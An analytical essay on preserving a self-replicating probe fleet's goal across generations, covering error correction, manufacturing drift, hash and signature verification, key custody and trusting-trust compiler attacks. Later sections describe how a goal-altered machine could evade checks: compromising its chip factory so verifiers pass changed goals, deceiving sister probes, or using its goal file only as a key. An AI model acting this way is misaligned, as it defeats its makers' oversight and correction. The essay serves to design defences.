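If three machines each err independently 1 per cent of the time, and a voter that takes their majority errs 0.1 per cent of the time, the result is wrong about 0.13 per cent of the time, mostly because of the voter. A system with a single output wire can't be more reliable than the last part before that wire.

Von Neumann found that repeated voting helps only if each part fails less than one time in six. Above that rate, the answers become increasingly random, however accurate they were at the start. He could guarantee that the method works for any circuit only if parts failed less than 0.73 per cent of the time, although he thought a more elaborate design could relax that limit. The bigger problem was the number of parts, which roughly triples with each step in the longest chain of operations. A chain of ten steps needs about 59,000 times as many, and he called the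 procedure impractical.

His second method, multiplexing, carries every signal on a bundle of wires instead of a single one. The signal means yes if nearly all the wires are on and no if nearly all are off. After each operation, a restoring stage resets the wires that disagree to match the majority. A few faulty parts don't change the result, because a wrong answer requires a large share of the bundle to fail at once, and the designer can make that as unlikely as needed by adding wires.

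Forethought describes a simpler modern version. The computer splits a long calculation into parts, runs each part several times on different hardware and feeds the most common answer into the next part. For a calculation of *w* operations, the number of repeats needed grows only in proportion to log *w*, so the total work grows as *w* log *w*. If each operation fails once in a million and the voting is sound, a calculation of 10^15 operations has a 1 per cent chance of any error with five runs of each part. For 10^30 operations, nine runs would leave about 126 errors, but eleven would reduce the chance of any error to about one in 2,000.

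### Machines that correct themselves

The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving applied the same mathematics to AI in *Increasingly bizarre typos?*. He mainly argues that a moderate amount of error correction is almost as good as an infinite amount. Getting a poor component's error rate down to one in a thousand may take a lot of machinery, but after that, errors fall exponentially as more copies of the machinery are added. Humans lack enough error correction in many areas because evolution provided it unevenly. An AI that designs itself could build in enough everywhere to make its errors negligible whenever it chose to.

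A transistor that fails 10 per cent of the time is under von Neumann's limit of one in six, but his simple voting scheme would settle at an error rate of about 15 per cent, which is worse than the transistor alone. Reducing errors below the transistor's own rate would require a whole bundle of wires to carry each signal. A probe's makers would do better to start with good transistors, which already exist.

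The first of Irving's two caveats is that "error" has no clear meaning for loose, human-style thinking, and defining it in general would be as hard as specifying an AI formally. He replies that recognising a mistake in a thought is often much easier than having the thought, and that error correction works wherever this is true. He draws on P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproven conjecture that some problems are far harder to solve than their answers are to check.

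The second caveat concerns the words "whenever it wanted to". Useful ideas often come from loose associations, and a mind that suppressed every deviation would think slowly and rigidly. Irving expects the best level of error to lie near the boundary between rigour and noise. He considers the conflict between creativity and accuracy mostly illusory, because a machine could reach an idea by loose association and then repeat the reasoning with heavy checking before acting on it.

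The first caveat hardly matters for a stored file, since any bit that differs from the original is an error. It matters much more for changes caused by learning. If a probe comes to believe that a smoothly running factory is happy, it has no original bit to compare the belief with, and the belief may pass every check the probe can think of. The second caveat is a problem for the makers, because a copy whose goals have already changed will use its error correction to protect the new goals just as effectively. Irving notes that people similarly reinforce some of their mistakes for decades instead of catching them.

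### When the assumptions fail

Nobody can test an error rate of 2 × 10^-31 directly. A machine that had checked a trillion bits a second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10^29 bits and probably found no failures. The rate is calculated instead, so its reliability depends on the assumptions behind the calculation.

Error correction depends on discrete symbols. A bit that has drifted slightly is still closer to its original value than to the other, so the computer can restore it exactly. A continuous value has no fixed levels, so the computer can't tell what to restore it to. If each generation copied the strength of an analogue connection with a random error of 0.1 per cent, the errors would add up to about 14 per cent after 20,000 generations. Forethought sees little danger here, because almost all present AI runs on discrete numbers and digital machines can imitate analogue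 ones as precisely as needed.

It also assumes that errors occur independently, which is more doubtful. Von Neumann made this assumption for simplicity and admitted that letting faults depend on each other would be a good deal more realistic. If each probe had a one-in-a-billion chance of an event that corrupts most of its 41 copies at once, this would happen to about 100 probes in a fleet of 10^11, and the expected 0.02 wrong bits would no longer be a useful measure of the risk.

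Radiation can cause such events on a small scale, since one energetic particle may flip several neighbouring cells. Engineers therefore spread each block over distant parts of the memory. If neighbouring cells all belong to different blocks, a particle that corrupts 100 of them damages only one bit in each of 100 blocks, which even Hamming's code can repair.

Storing several copies of each bit in one computer doesn't help if a meteor hits the computer. Forethought argues that such large events are rare and usually noticeable, so an institution can keep its data at many distant sites and replace any copy it loses. If each of five sites has an independent 0.1 per cent chance per day of losing its copy, and a replacement takes a day, the chance of losing all five at once during a billion years is about 0.04 per cent. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of five sites takes 25 stored bits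 for every useful one.

Backups on a planet can be kept at distant sites, but a probe between stars can store its own only inside its hull. The nearest other backups may be on sister probes several light-years away, so the size of the file matters a great deal. Over an optimistic link of a million bits a second, a sister could send a goal of 10^9 bits in 17 minutes, plus years for the signal to travel. The full 10^18 bits would take about 32,000 years. A probe that has lost most of its library could therefore recover its goal but might no longer have the programs to carry it out.

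A fault in a shared design is harder to notice than physical damage such as a meteor strike. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor was found to give slightly wrong answers to certain divisions because every chip of that design was missing some entries from a table. Three of these chips voting on one of those divisions would have agreed on the wrong answer. In a line of probes, the error-correcting code would preserve a flaw like this in the blueprint, and every descendant would inherit it.

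The makers could have several teams design different processors and have the processors vote on each result. This helps, but less than one would hope, because separately designed processors can still fail together. In a 1980s experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

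Individual processors can also give wrong results without crashing or raising an alarm, which engineers call silent data corruption. In 2021 engineers at Meta described a processor that gave 0 as the whole-number part of 1.1^53, which should be 156, although it got 1.1^52 right. A program that used the result to work out file sizes treated some files as empty and skipped them, so data went missing from a database. Google reported the same year that it was finding a few such faulty cores per several thousand machines. Alibaba, which tested more than a million processors, reported in 2023 that about 3.6 in 10,000 had such faults. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, it traced six of 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days to silent corruption, a count that leaves out any errors nobody noticed.

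If each probe had 1,000 processors and Alibaba's rate applied, about 30 per cent of probes would have at least one bad processor. An error-correcting code doesn't protect against errors a processor makes before the check bits are computed. If a probe loads its goal, miscalculates part of it and writes the result back with new check bits, the code will preserve the wrong version.

The remedy is to have several processors do the same work and compare their results before anything goes into permanent storage. With three processors, a majority will be faulty in about 39,000 probes across the fleet. With five, that falls to about 47 probes, and with seven, the expected number is 0.06. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because a faulty majority does harm only if its members agree on the same wrong answer. But they are based on the failure rate of fairly new chips from Earth's best factories.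 A probe has to use processors that another probe made from local ore, and flaws in that probe's equipment could easily affect all seven.

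## Keeping the factory accurate from one generation to the next

A probe can have a perfect blueprint and still build a bad machine. If the spindle on its lathe has worn loose, the lathe cuts slightly oval shafts. When one of those shafts goes into the next probe's lathe, that lathe cuts shafts that are even less round, from the same blueprint.

### Ribosomes that make ribosomes

Living cells have the same problem. A cell keeps its blueprints in DNA, and large structures called ribosomes read working copies of them and build proteins. Ribosomes contain a lot of protein, so each generation of ribosomes makes the protein for the next. A ribosome that makes mistakes can build faulty replacements, which may then make more mistakes.

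Cells copy data far more accurately than they build machinery. *Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis* gives an error rate of about 1 in 100 million for copying DNA and 1 in 10,000 for building proteins. According to *Evolution of Robustness to Protein Mistranslation by Accelerated Protein Turnover*, single-celled organisms often copy their genomes perfectly but never build a perfect set of proteins.

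In 1963 the chemist Leslie Orgel suggested that this feedback could make errors grow until the cell died, and that it might explain ageing. Biologists call this an error catastrophe, a name they also use for Manfred Eigen's error threshold, which concerns mutation in a population. Orgel corrected the argument in *The maintenance of the accuracy of protein synthesis* (1970), noting that errors grow without limit only if ribosomes pass on their faults strongly enough. According to *On the translational error theory of aging* (Edelmann and Gallant, 1977), the error rate either climbs until it kills the cell or settles at a steady level.

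Biologists still disagree about whether runaway errors cause ageing. *Premature aging in mice* describes the theory as refuted, mainly by theoretical arguments and studies of bacteria, but mentions contrary evidence from mammalian cells. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translational fidelity and longevity are genetically linked*, compared 235 yeast strains and found no overall relation between error rate and lifespan. They think the short-lived strains died of other causes before errors could matter. Among the longest-lived tenth, strains with fewer errors did live longer (a correlation of −0.55). Replacing one gene in a parent strain cut its errors by about 8 per cent and lengthened its life by about 9 per cent.

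Lines of cells have kept dividing for billions of years, so their errors must usually settle at a stable level, whatever happens in an ageing body. Marinko (2026), a metallurgist by training, doubts in *What the Comments Taught Me* that probes could use the same method. He argues that life succeeds by tolerating enormous error and discarding most of its offspring, while a probe has to build a specified machine to set tolerances within decades. Letting failed probes die out would also not remove a probe that had lost only the order to create happy lives, since it could still copy itself.

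### Kowald's model

Kowald (2015), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, uses the idea of an error catastrophe to explain why no alien probe seems to have reached the solar system. He proposes that each probe builds slightly worse machinery than its parent, until one can't build a working copy at all. This can happen even if the data in the probes' computers never changes.

Too little is known about self-replicating machines for a realistic model, so he made a toy one. A probe's function, S, starts at 1, and each generation keeps a fixed fraction q of it. After n generations,

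S(n) = q^n

Worse machinery also works more slowly. The time to build the next generation is

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

where S_d is the level of function at which copying stops and k sets the overall speed. As S falls towards S_d, the bottom of the fraction shrinks towards zero and the building time grows without limit.

Kowald chose q = 0.95, so each generation loses 5 per cent of the remaining function, and S_d = 0.1. He set k at 425 so that the first copy takes 500 years, because 425 / (0.95 − 0.1) = 500. In his model, stars are 5 light-years apart and the probes fly at a hundredth of the speed of light, so each flight takes another 500 years.

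| Generation | Distance from home (light-years) | Function left | Years to build copies | Total years since launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 95% | 500 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 50 | 60% | 850 | 11,600 |
| 20 | 100 | 36% | 1,640 | 29,000 |
| 30 | 150 | 21% | 3,710 | 60,000 |
| 40 | 200 | 13% | 14,900 | 144,000 |
| 44 | 220 | 10.5% | 90,900 | 324,000 |

The first 100 light-years take 29,000 years and the next 100 another 114,000. Generation 45 would have 9.9 per cent of its original function, just under the breakdown level, so the probes never get past 225 light-years. Without the decline in function, they would have covered that distance in 45,000 years.

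The limit depends heavily on q, which Kowald picked for illustration. If each generation lost 1 per cent instead of 5, the line would last 229 generations and reach about 1,145 light-years. To cross the galaxy in 20,000 generations, it could lose only about 0.012 per cent each time. Longer flights would also extend its reach, to about 2,200 light-years at Kowald's 5 per cent loss if stops were 50 light-years apart.

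### Why builders might choose an imprecise probe

Kowald accepts that engineers could in principle build a probe that never deteriorates, just as cells avoid an error catastrophe, but he argues that no civilisation would have a reason to do so.

Kowald expects self-replicating probes to grow out of mining equipment. Machines that can already make parts from asteroid ore need only the right blueprints to copy themselves, so the extra cost is small. But the benefit shrinks with distance, because faraway stars pose less of a military threat and each new system adds fewer discoveries. The results also take a long time to arrive, since probes would need 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light-years away. Long-lived animals on Earth live 100 to 200 years, and Kowald estimates that people who had abolished ageing would live about 1,000 years before an accident or disease killed them. He concludes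 that makers with such lifespans would want quick results from nearby stars.

According to Kowald, a factory's accuracy affects how quickly it can copy itself. A very imprecise factory can't finish a probe, and a slightly better one finishes slowly because its equipment works badly. A very precise factory is also slow, because it rejects many parts and has to build more inspection machines. Copying is fastest at an accuracy between these extremes, which Kowald argues is too low to prevent an error catastrophe. Builders might choose a somewhat higher accuracy to reach more stars, but it would still be too low for a line of probes to last forever.

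He gives no figures for that trade-off, but some can be calculated from his model. Suppose a careful design never declines but takes 1,000 years to build each generation, twice as long as the fast design at its best. After 3,000 years, the fast design has reached its third star and the careful one its second. The careful design catches up about 33,000 years after launch, at about 110 light-years. Makers who care only about the next few thousand years would therefore choose the fast design, though they would gain very little.

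Makers who want happy lives across the galaxy have the opposite incentive. The careful design would cross the galaxy in about 30 million years, 10 million more than an imaginary fast probe that never wore out, while Kowald's probes would stop after a few hundred thousand of its hundred billion stars. His explanation for the absence of alien probes also has to hold for every civilisation, since a single patient one could fill the galaxy. He assumes that all makers are living beings who prefer results within their own lifetimes, but some people care about what happens after they die, and a civilisation of stored minds might not expect to die.

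The saving from low precision is also doubtful. Marinko agrees that precision is very expensive, but a factory can't always give up a little of it. A speck of oxide a micrometre across (a thousandth of a millimetre) can start a crack that destroys a steel bearing. Computer chips need silicon about 99.9999999 per cent pure, and a few parts per billion of the wrong element can stop a chip from working. A real line of factories might therefore run normally for many generations and then fail suddenly, instead of declining by 5 per cent each generation.

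### A line whose errors settle

Kowald's formula has no step that restores quality. The rule that Zheng and colleagues take from Orgel leaves room for one:

e(n+1) = a + b·e(n)

Here e(n) is the error in generation n, a is the fresh error that each generation adds, and b is the share of its parent's error that a new probe inherits. If b is below 1, the error settles at a / (1 − b). If b is 1 or more, it keeps growing. The table shows a factory that starts without error and adds one micrometre of error to a part in each generation.

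| Share inherited (b) | Error after 10 generations (micrometres) | After 45 generations | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 36 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 45 | None |
| 1.05 | 12.6 | 160 | None |

The final error also has to be low enough for the part to work, as Zheng and colleagues argue for cells. If a bearing can tolerate an error of 5 micrometres, b must be no higher than 0.8.

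Kowald's model is a special case of this rule. If L is the function a probe has lost, so that L = 1 − S, then losing 5 per cent of whatever remains gives

L(n+1) = 0.05 + 0.95·L(n)

The loss settles at 0.05 / (1 − 0.95) = 1, so the probe eventually loses all function. Each probe inherits all of its parent's loss and adds more, and nothing restores the lost function.

The line of probes never stops if each new probe undoes even a tenth of its parent's loss before adding its own. The factor of 0.95 becomes 0.855, and function settles at about 66 per cent. Copying then takes about 770 years, and the line would cross the galaxy in about 25 million years. Undoing only 1 per cent of the loss would also keep the line going, though each generation would take about 7,100 years to build the next. Kowald's 225-light-year limit therefore holds only if the machinery, besides being imperfect, never recovers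 any of its parent's lost accuracy.

Nobody has measured b for a self-copying factory, because nobody has built one. The value of b may also change over time. Zheng and colleagues suggest that b could rise as a cell ages, and a worn factory might likewise pass on more of its faults than a new one.

### Measuring against atoms

The size of b depends mainly on what a new probe uses to check its measurements. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), an essay about self-replicating machines, describes a parent whose gauge reads 1 per cent high. The parent uses it to set its offspring's gauge, which then has the same error. The offspring cuts every part about 1 per cent too small and records each one as correct. (The essay describes the parts as too large, but a gauge that reads high makes them too small.) For that error b is 1, and comparing the two probes would not reveal it.

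A probe can work out the length of a second and a metre from physical constants, without trusting its parent's instruments. Since 2019 the International System of Units has defined all its base units through fixed constants of nature. A second is 9,192,631,770 cycles of the radiation from a particular change of state in a caesium atom, and a metre is the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second. Caesium atoms are the same around every star, so these definitions work wherever the probe is.

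To measure a part, the probe could build a laser and tune it to a colour that a known atom or molecule absorbs, which fixes the wavelength of the light. It would split the beam and bounce one half off a moving mirror. When the halves meet again, the light brightens and dims once for every half-wavelength the mirror has moved, so counting these cycles gives the distance. With a red laser of 633 nanometres, a movement of 100 millimetres produces about 316,000 cycles.

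The instrument is still made with the parent's tools, so b doesn't fall to zero. A badly cut mount might tilt the beam by a thousandth of a radian, or about a twentieth of a degree, which would change the measurement by only half a micrometre per metre. A tilt ten times larger would cause an error a hundred times larger, or 50 micrometres per metre. A line that usually recovers from its errors could therefore have one very bad generation after which the errors keep growing.

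Even without such a reference, crude tools can sometimes make more accurate ones. Machinists have long made flat plates by working three rough ones against each other in alternating pairs. Two plates can wear into a matching dome and bowl, but three can all fit one another only if they are all flat. Randy Chung, a reader of Marinko's essay, argued that a probe could similarly start with simple tools and build better ones in stages, as people did. Marinko didn't rule this out, but replied that it depends on the number of stages and how much each one requires. He added that early toolmakers could draw on a planet's concentrated ores, water and air.

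Accurate length measurement also won't catch every fault. A bearing can have exactly the right diameter and still contain a speck of oxide that will crack it, so the probe needs other instruments to check what its parts are made of. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, lists semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and insulation as the hardest parts for a probe to make for itself. The probe would also need semiconductors and sensors to build its checking instruments. The recursion essay gives a guess of 10,000 different components with 100 specifications each, or a million specifications in all. If errors in even one vital specification grow unchecked, the whole line of probes can fail.

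The makers could send master gauges from home instead, but those can change too. Until 2019, a metal cylinder near Paris defined the kilogram. Over about a century, it and its official copies drifted apart by up to about 50 micrograms, and nobody could tell which had changed.

### Whether error coding can do the same job

Ellery argues that error detection and correction coding eliminates the cumulative error catastrophe that Kowald describes. But such coding repairs damaged bits, and in Kowald's model the bits are never damaged. Ellery comes closer to an answer when he proposes precision measurement and calibration to maintain manufacturing quality over the generations. He gives no error rates, though, and the source he cites is a popular history of precision engineering.

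Coding does make calibration more useful, though. A locksmith who cuts each key from its code number avoids the errors that build up when keys are copied from other copies. With an intact blueprint, each generation can likewise aim for the original 40 millimetres instead of the size of its parent's part, but the probe must still be able to measure a millimetre correctly.

Engineers could also apply the principle behind digital codes to the parts themselves. A child can build a straighter wall with Lego bricks than with plain blocks lined up by eye, because the studs pull each brick into one of a few allowed positions. A factory that made probes from parts that snap together could correct small assembly errors at every joint in the same way. But the moulds would still wear, so the factory would need to keep measuring them.

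### How worn machinery could damage a goal

Kowald wrote that probes, unlike living colonists, would never change their minds or question their mission once started. But his probes might not stay that reliable as they wear out.

Memory chips are one way that factory errors could alter a probe's goal. With 41 copies of each bit and 1 per cent of stored bits flipping between repairs, majority voting leaves almost no errors. If wear in the chip factory raised the flip rate to 10 per cent, voting would leave about 36 million wrong bits in every machine. Some could fall in the text of the goal or in the program that reads it, and the next probe would copy the damage exactly. *Phenotypic and Genetic Consequences of Protein Damage* describes a similar process in cells, where proteins copy and repair the DNA, so faulty proteins could cause new mutations.

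A probe with faulty sensors can fail to carry out an order even if the order's text survives intact. If an inherited flaw made a probe's receiver miss the radio beacons on settled stars, the probe and its descendants would keep launching copies and never move on to creating happy lives. This would continue until one of them checked its receiver against something other than its parent's receiver.

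Sometimes a sensor helps to define the goal. A probe might use a detector to decide which minds are happy, and if the detector's threshold shifted a little in each generation, the probe's definition of happiness would shift too. Physical constants can't be used to calibrate this detector, because no atomic signal marks the boundary between a happy mind and an unhappy one. The makers could instead store recordings of minds, labeled with their own verdicts, and have every new probe calibrate its detector against them. An error-correcting code would keep the recordings exact, but the verdicts would cover only the kinds of mind the makers had thought to include.

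Such faults can also spread through much of a fleet before the line fails. In Kowald's model, about nine-tenths of the volume the probes eventually reach lies more than 100 light-years from home. Every probe at that distance has about a third of its original function or less, and most can still build copies. A fault in the happiness detector doesn't slow copying, so every later generation could inherit it, whereas a fault that stops copying ends its own branch.

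## Checking a copy before it is switched on

A faulty probe is easiest to stop before it is switched on. Its parent can still read every bit of its memory, and rejecting it uses only the time and material needed to build another. After the probe has left for the next star, some other machine has to find and catch it.

### The check

After a parent writes its orders, blueprints and library into a new probe's memory, and the error-correcting code repairs whatever it can, the parent reads the data back and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit fingerprint from a file of any size. The parent compares the result with the hash that the makers computed from the original before launch.

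A processor that hashes two gigabytes a second would need about two years to hash 10^18 bits. A thousand processors could finish in 17 hours if each hashed different blocks and they then combined the results in pairs until one fingerprint remained. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle invented this arrangement, called a hash tree, in the late 1970s. With one-megabyte blocks, the parent can find a damaged block in 37 steps from the top of the tree and rewrite only that block.

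A randomly corrupted file has the same 256-bit hash as the original with a probability of one in 2^256, or about 10^-77. Even if all 10^11 probes received corrupted data, the chance that any of them would pass is about 10^-66, so accidental damage to the file is no longer a serious risk. The "simple checksum" that Wiley had in mind does need to be long, since a 32-bit checksum would let about 23 of those corrupted probes through.

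The machine that checks a new probe can also be faulty. Most faults in it would produce a wrong hash, so the parent would reject a sound probe and waste some metal. The dangerous fault is a comparison circuit that reports a match whatever it receives. If one new probe in a thousand has a corrupted goal file and one verifier in a million has this fault, about 100 altered probes would pass in a fleet of 100 billion.

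The parent therefore has to test the verifier too. It can give the verifier the original goal file and several copies damaged in different ways, including one with a single bit flipped. The verifier must accept the original and reject every damaged copy. If such tests expose 999 of every 1,000 stuck verifiers, the expected number of altered probes falls to 0.1. A second verifier of a different design would reduce that number further, unless the two share a weakness.

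The comparison also fails if a forger has replaced the stored hash along with the goal file. The makers can prevent this with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can make and anyone with the matching public key can check. They sign the hash once, before launch, and the signature is valid for every faithful copy because each carries the same goal file.

If the makers never intend to change the goal, they don't need a signature. They can build the hash into the design of the verifier chip, and then there is no secret key for anyone to steal, but they can never correct a mistake in the orders.

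### Where to keep the secret key

Makers who want to be able to revise the orders have to keep the secret key somewhere.

| Place | Time to approve a change 50,000 light-years out | What a forger needs |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 100,000 years, for a question and an answer | The key at home |
| Every probe | Seconds | The key from any one probe |
| Split among seven neighbouring probes, any five of which can sign | Decades | Five of the seven |

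A key at home is the easiest to guard, and the delay affects only revisions. Copying goes on meanwhile.

A signing key stored on every probe would be in 10^11 places. If one probe in a billion ever leaked it, there would be about 100 leaks, and any of them would let a forger sign orders for the whole fleet. An altered copy would already have the key, so it could sign its changed goal as genuine.

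The key is split cryptographically so that each of the seven machines holds a share and any five shares together can produce a signature, without any machine ever holding the whole key. If each machine independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being altered, the chance that at least five of the seven are altered is about 2 × 10^-14. If each machine is independently unavailable 10 per cent of the time, the group is unable to sign about 2.6 per cent of the time.

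Seven probes with the same design and similar experiences are not independent, though. An argument that persuades one of them to abandon the goal of happy lives may well persuade five. As the frontier moves outwards, new groups need their own keys, so each group has to vouch for the next, and one corrupt group can lead to a whole branch of corrupt ones.

### How hashes and signatures age

To replace a signed goal file, a forger has to find a different file with the same hash. A machine that tried 10^30 files a second for four million years would test about 10^44 files and have about a 10^-33 chance of finding a match. The danger is therefore that somebody discovers a weakness in the hashing method, rather than that a forger has enough computing power.

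Hash methods have been broken within decades of their introduction. MD5 dates from 1992, and in 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues produced two different files with the same MD5 hash. Researchers did the same in 2017 for SHA-1, which dates from 1995. Both attacks let someone prepare a pair of matching files, which helps a forger only if the makers can be persuaded to sign one of them. Matching a file that the makers have already signed is much harder, and nobody has published a practical way to do it even for MD5. A goal file signed before launch might therefore remain secure long after researchers have produced matching pairs for its hash method.

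Signatures are more fragile because someone could, in principle, work out the secret key from the public key. The common older methods, RSA and elliptic curves, rely on this being difficult. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly.

In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two signature standards designed to withstand quantum computers. ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of certain lattice problems, where a lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions and descends from another of Merkle's inventions. Its signatures are larger, at 7,856 bytes or more, and NIST intends it as a backup in case someone breaks ML-DSA.

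No known attack can break the signature methods in the standards with a realistic amount of computing, on an ordinary or a quantum computer. Nobody has proved that no such attack exists, and NIST does not specify how long the methods will stay safe. Rainbow, another signature method, had reached the final round of NIST's competition when Ward Beullens showed in 2022 that he could recover a secret key in a weekend on a laptop. The standards also do not protect against a stolen key or a faulty chip.

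The makers can reduce the risk by requiring two signatures from unrelated methods. If each method has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing during the voyage, the chance that both fail is 1 per cent. The makers can also send a replacement public key signed with the old one, but this works only if the key arrives before a forgery does. A warning and a forgery sent from home at the same moment would arrive together, since both travel at the speed of light. An altered probe at the frontier is in a much better position if it finds the weakness itself. It can deceive a neighbour five years later, while a warning from home may take 50,000 years to reach that neighbour.

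### Who checks the checker

All these checks run on programs and chips that the parent made. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) showed how badly that can go wrong with an attack on the compiler, the program that translates source code into the machine code that computers run.

A compiler is often written in its own language, so each version compiles the next. In Thompson's first, harmless example, a programmer teaches a compiler a new symbol by writing the symbol's numerical code, 11, into the compiler's source and compiling it. The programmer can then delete the number from the source, because the compiled program already contains it and will pass it on to every later version.

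He then did the same with a trapdoor. He changed the compiler to add a password he knew whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change that inserted both changes whenever the compiler compiled a compiler. He compiled this version once, restored the clean source and recompiled. The source no longer contained either change, but compilers built from it using the altered version still had both. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He added that similar changes would be harder to find at lower levels, and that one in a processor's built-in instructions would be almost impossible to detect.

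*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes a test for this attack. The tester takes the published source code of the suspect compiler, A, and compiles it with a different, trusted compiler, T. The result, X, won't match A, because T translates differently, but if T compiles faithfully, X does whatever the source describes. The tester then uses X to compile the same source code, which produces Y. Y should match A bit for bit if A came from its published source, and would differ if A contained Thompson's changes.

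T may be slow and produce clumsy code, and it may even have a hidden change, as long as A doesn't have the same one. The compilers also have to give the same output every time, so the test fails if, for instance, they stamp each file with the date. A match shows that the source code accurately describes the program, but someone still has to read the source to check what the program does.

Wear in a chip factory would almost never produce anything like Thompson's attack, which needs two precise changes that work together. But a probe with changed goals that wanted its descendants to pass inspection could make both changes on purpose. It could leave the verifier's blueprint untouched and alter its chip factory so that each new verifier accepted the changed goals and each new chip factory contained the same alteration.

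Wheeler's test works for the verifier's software and for the digital patterns from which the factory makes its chips. The probe needs a T from outside its own line, which a sister probe could supply if its branch split off before the alteration. The sister could compile the source and send back only the 256-bit hash of Y. The test would take about ten years between stars 5 light-years apart, because the signals must travel both ways.

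Checking that a finished chip matches its pattern is harder. No two chips are atomically identical, so the probe would have to photograph the layers and compare them with the pattern, using cameras that the suspect factory may have built. A verifier simple enough to inspect by eye would make this easier. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve*, propose vacuum-tube electronics for a self-replicating factory on the Moon, because the tubes need only a few materials. A circuit that computes a 256-bit hash needs roughly ten thousand logic gates, so a vacuum-tube version would be about as big as the room-sized computers of the 1940s. If it processed 1,000 blocks of 512 bits a second, it would check a goal file of 10^9 bits in 33 minutes, but the full 10^18 bits would take about 62,000 years. This is another reason to keep the goal file small and separate.

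Programmers are already reducing what they have to trust in this way. In 2023 the developers of Guix, a system for building and distributing software, reported that they could build their compilers starting from a 357-byte program, although they still had to trust some larger helper programs.

A trustworthy verifier can also check a different file from the one the probe will use. If an altered memory controller sends the verifier the original goal and later sends the probe's main processor a different one, the check passes even though the probe is altered. The verifier therefore has to write the data it has checked into the new probe's memory itself.

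### How AI developers check which model is running

When an AI program copies itself to another computer, the main thing to check is the model's weights. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for signing them, with contributions from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The tool hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes and signs the list. Anyone who downloads the model can then confirm that nobody has replaced the weights since the publisher signed them. NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalogue the same year.

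A signed download doesn't show which model a distant computer is running, so engineers check that with remote attestation. The chip maker puts a secret key into each processor, which hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with that key. Someone far away can then check the signature and compare the hash with the one they expected. Apple has used this since 2024 for its cloud AI service, where an iPhone sends a request only to servers whose software hash appears in a public list.

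Attestation can be trusted only if the key inside the chip stays secret. In October 2025 researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which they used equipment costing under $1,000 to record the traffic between an Intel server's processor and its memory, then recovered attestation keys from the recording. With such a key, the owner of a computer can forge an attestation that it is running software it isn't running.

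Outsiders can also compare a model's answers with those of the published weights. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and the answers from 11 of them differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. The services may have compressed the models to save money. The test doesn't require trusting any chip, but it would miss a change that rarely affects the answers.

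Attestation would help less among probes than among computers on Earth. Intel and NVIDIA are separate from the people whose computers they vouch for, whereas a probe's parent also makes its chips. An altered parent can put a genuine key into an altered child, so attestation between probes shows that a machine comes from the same lineage but gives little evidence of whether its goals are intact.

### Machines that cannot build after an alteration

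The makers could design the probe so that a bad copy cannot reproduce, instead of relying on a parent to reject it. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, suggest using a checksum as an activation key. If the key is wrong, the machine stops building, marks itself for disposal or destroys itself.

As with any checksum, the weak point is the routine that decides whether to stop. On the processors in most personal computers, the instructions "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ by a single bit, so one flip could make the routine accept corrupted copies and reject sound ones. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, asked whether designers had audited a replicator against every probable small mutation. For a checking routine of 100,000 bits, testing every single flip takes 100,000 simulations, and testing every pair takes about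 5 billion. Both are feasible, but each additional flip tested at once multiplies the work by tens of thousands.

Encryption can remove the decision about whether to switch a copy on. Yudkowsky's essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, on Read the Sequences, describes a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to encrypt a replicator's instructions so that one flipped bit scrambles all of them. The idea was circulating by 1991, when a contributor to an online discussion credited it to Merkle. Schneider (1991), in *Re: Hardware Error Checking*, replied that it was an elegant solution and cited Shannon's work on noise. An error-correcting code repairs a flipped bit, while this kind of encryption makes it fatal. A probe needs both, with the code applied to the encrypted data, or a single cosmic ray could leave it unable to replicate.

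The encryption method also matters, because in counter mode, a common method, a flipped bit in the encrypted file changes only the same bit of the decrypted file. The designers would need a method in which every decrypted bit depends on every encrypted bit.

The same trick can tie the blueprints to the goal. The makers hash the goal file and use the hash as a key to encrypt the blueprints. To build anything, a probe must hash its own goal file and decrypt the blueprints with the result. If the third order has lost a word, the key is wrong and the blueprints come out as noise. There is no comparison circuit to jam. The probe does all of this locally, so communication delays over light-years don't affect it.

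If the makers revise the goal, they don't need to send all the blueprints again. They can encrypt the blueprints with a random 256-bit master key, and encrypt only that key with the hash of the goal. They then only need to send the revised goal and the master key encrypted with the new hash.

This partly provides the safeguard Tipler wanted, because a probe now can't reproduce without the text of the third order, though it doesn't have to obey that text. A probe that no longer cares about happy lives can keep the old file and use it only as a key. It also has the master key whenever it builds, so it could lock the blueprints to a new goal. The lock protects against accidental damage to the goal file, but a long hash already catches that, so the lock's main advantage is that it still works when the verifier fails.

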